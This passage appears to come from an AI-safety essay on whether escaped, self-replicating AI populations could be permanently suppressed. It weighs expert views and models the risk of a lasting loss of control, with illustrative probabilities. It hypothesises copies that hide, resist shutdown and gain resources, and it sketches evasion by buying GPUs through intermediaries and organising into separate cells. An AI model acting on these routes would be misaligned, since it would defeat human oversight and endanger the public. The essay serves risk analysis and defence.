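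Making a return less dangerous may therefore be more useful than trying to prove that no copy is left. Gruetzemacher proposes robots that stop working unless people regularly renew an authorisation built into the hardware, and power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override. He sees such measures as a way to turn "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, the severity of a loss of control depends partly on how critical the systems an AI deals with are, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. If people reduced all three before lifting restrictions, the same number of surviving copies could do less harm.

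### The dispute over a point of no return

In 2024, AI safety researchers argued over whether the first AI able to replicate and adapt in the wild would mark a point of no return. Some thought it would, and compared such an AI to an endemic virus. They argued that once its weights were circulating on file-sharing networks, nobody could delete every copy, and copies that survived in one place could spread again. Shutting down the internet would cut off supplies to cities, and even then copies could remain on local machines. These researchers did not expect the first such AIs to kill everyone, but they feared that the copies best at hiding, resisting shutdown and gaining resources would survive, and that over time this selection could push the population towards taking over.

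Sceptics replied that the agents would have to operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find and delete them. To remain a serious threat, they would also need to improve as fast as the leading companies' AI, despite having far less computing power. Growth would make them easier to catch, since an operation that spent millions of dollars on computing would attract the police, as a large criminal organisation does. The sceptics agreed that an escaped superintelligence would be terrible. For less capable AI, they worried more about the millions of copies that companies would deploy on purpose, some of them in very sensitive work.

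A middle view was that people might be unable to shut the agents down completely, but the agents could not take over by these means alone. Agents of roughly human ability could buy GPUs through intermediaries, run them in ordinary offices and organise into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks with that structure very hard to eliminate. Governments could still keep the agents away from most of the world's GPUs and limit their numbers. If this view is right, suppression is the most likely outcome.

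The 2026 replication experiments have since made the debate's starting point more realistic, but they did not test whether a population could survive a determined effort to remove it or would become more dangerous over the years.

The argument from selection applies only if copies differ in ways they pass on. Selection among copies with the same weights can't make the model more capable. But their instructions, stored notes and supporting code can vary, and some copies might retrain themselves or switch to a newer model. Selection could therefore fairly soon make a population better at hiding, but large gains in general ability would probably require retraining or a new model.

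The sceptics' argument depends on AI companies continuing to advance and on defenders using the results. If governments decided AI was becoming too dangerous and paused its development, the companies would stop pulling ahead, while the escaped agents might keep improving. The sceptics answered that a world able to enforce such a pause could also cut off most of the agents' computing power. Others thought cutting off the agents would be harder than stopping the companies, which have employees and large data centres that inspectors can visit.

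This disagreement matters for the choice test because an escaped population could make it unsafe to slow AI development, even if it never took over and most people never noticed it. People would then lose one of their most important ways to correct course. The sceptics' main reason for expecting the danger to shrink would also be a reason never to stop development, so the population might pass the shrinking-danger test only because people had given up an option the choice test is meant to protect.

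### How a small yearly risk adds up

Permanent suppression has to succeed every year, so even a small yearly risk of failure can matter a lot. The following figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real risk.

Suppose that people have a 0.5% chance each year of permanently losing control of a suppressed population. Over 100 years, these risks add up to 0.5. If each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of still controlling the population is about *e*^(−0.5), or 61%. Over 500 years, the total is 2.5 and the chance falls to 8%. If the annual risk stays constant, the chance keeps falling toward zero, however small that risk is.

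Now suppose that the yearly risk starts at 1%, twice as high, but falls smoothly and halves every ten years. However long people wait, the total never exceeds

0.01 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 0.144.

The chance of keeping the population suppressed forever is therefore *e*^(−0.144), or about 87%. The table also includes a third pattern, in which the risk starts much lower but doubles every ten years.

| Yearly risk | Chance of holding for 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
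|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 8% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every decade | 90% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every decade | 96% | 64% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Of the three patterns, the one that ends worst looks safest for the first 20 years, and the other two are nearly identical at that point. After two decades without a disaster, people would therefore have little evidence of which pattern they were in. They would have to look at the causes of the risk, such as whether the copies were becoming more capable and how quickly defenders found them.

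A falling risk of losing control is not always enough for permanent suppression either. If an annual risk that started at 1% halved every 50 years, the chance of keeping the population suppressed forever would be 49%. If each halving took twice as long as the one before (10 years, then 20, then 40), the chance of keeping it suppressed would be 79% over 100 years and 50% over 10,000, and would continue to fall towards zero.

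The yearly risk should include only losses of control that people can't reverse. Control programmes lapse fairly often, and some recover, as Bioko did within a year. If control of an AI population lapsed in 5% of years and people recovered from nine lapses in ten, the yearly risk of an irreversible loss would be 0.5%. Raising the recovery rate to 99 in 100 would cut that risk to 0.05%, and the chance of avoiding an irreversible loss for 500 years would rise from 8% to 78%. Getting better at recovering from lapses could therefore help as much as preventing nine in ten of them.

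The assumption that years are independent is probably too optimistic because, as Carlsmith notes, a war, a natural disaster or another breakdown of order could give many AIs a reason to seek power at the same time. Such an event would also distract the people responsible for controlling them. The risk could then be tiny in most years and very high in a few, so a long quiet period would be even less reassuring than it appears from the table.

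### Which pattern to expect

The sceptics assume that escaped agents are stuck with old models and little computing power while defenders keep improving, so the risk should fall each year. If the agents can hide well but can't improve, and defences merely keep up with new software flaws, the risk could instead stay roughly constant. The middle view is compatible with both patterns, so people who hold it could agree that suppression is likely but disagree about whether it is recoverable.

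Replication is a point of no return only if the risk keeps rising or never falls far enough. The risk could rise through selection, through newer models that the agents download or steal, or through society's growing dependence on systems they can attack. None of these has to continue for ever. If a population improved for 20 years and then stopped, the risk would level off, and the outcome would depend on how high it had risen.

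New escapes could also raise the yearly risk. If every escape left behind a population that added 0.1 percentage points, ten escapes would add 1 point, and the chance of suppressing all ten for 100 years would be 37%. The true increase might be smaller because the same defences would work against several populations. Suppression may give people several attempts, but each failure makes the next one more dangerous, which is the main reason to doubt that it provides the unlimited retries Yudkowsky says they lack.

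Removing the escaped copies would not bring the risk to zero either. Stix and colleagues think society will probably become vulnerable to a loss of control as it gives AI systems more access and authority. They expect malfunctions to remain possible even if researchers solve alignment, so they define preparedness as holding this vulnerability in "perennial suspension". If they are right, people will need permanent defences whether or not any AI has escaped. Suppose other AI systems pose a 0.4% yearly risk of disaster and a suppressed population adds 0.1%. Removing the population would raise the chance of avoiding disaster for 100 years from 61% to 67%. That gain would be well worth having, but it is much smaller than the difference between a safe world and a doomed one.

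Suppression may also need to last only until someone finds a way to remove the copies or make them harmless. At a constant 0.5% risk of failure a year, people would have an 86% chance of holding the population for 30 years. If they then eradicated it, they would have done about as well as if the risk had halved every decade forever. Better AI could help people find such a method sooner, but the escaped copies might get access to better AI too.

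### When the burden would be a permanent loss

People could suppress an AI population permanently and still lose most of what they were trying to protect. Bostrom's account of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near its technological potential. Suppression could lead to this outcome if it required people to give up advanced computing for good.

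Suppression can cost a lot without permanently reducing humanity's potential. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year and suppressing the AI takes 1% of its output. People would reach any given level of wealth about six months later than without the AI. If suppression instead cut growth from 2% to 1%, the economy after 100 years would be 2.7 times its starting size rather than 7.2 times, and the gap would keep widening. Measures that slow research or cut people off from one another are therefore much more worrying than a large security budget.

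The burden could also be political. Authorities might want to inspect every computer that could run a hidden copy, and a government with that power could use it to watch its critics. It could also exaggerate the threat to keep its powers, since nobody could prove that the last copy was gone. If this led to a regime that people could not remove, the result would be one of Ord's inescapable dystopias and would fail the choice test however few copies survived. Independent courts and time limits on emergency powers would make this less likely, although if the powers had to be renewed every few years, control of the AI could lapse at each renewal.

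Even drastic measures need not be permanent. Gruetzemacher's proposal to leave networks disconnected indefinitely would do enormous harm while it lasted, and many people might die. But if people could replace the affected machines over a few decades and build networks they trusted, they would eventually get back the future they had given up, so the outcome would still be recoverable in Ord's sense. It would become unrecoverable if surviving copies of the AI could take over each new network, so that people could never safely reconnect.
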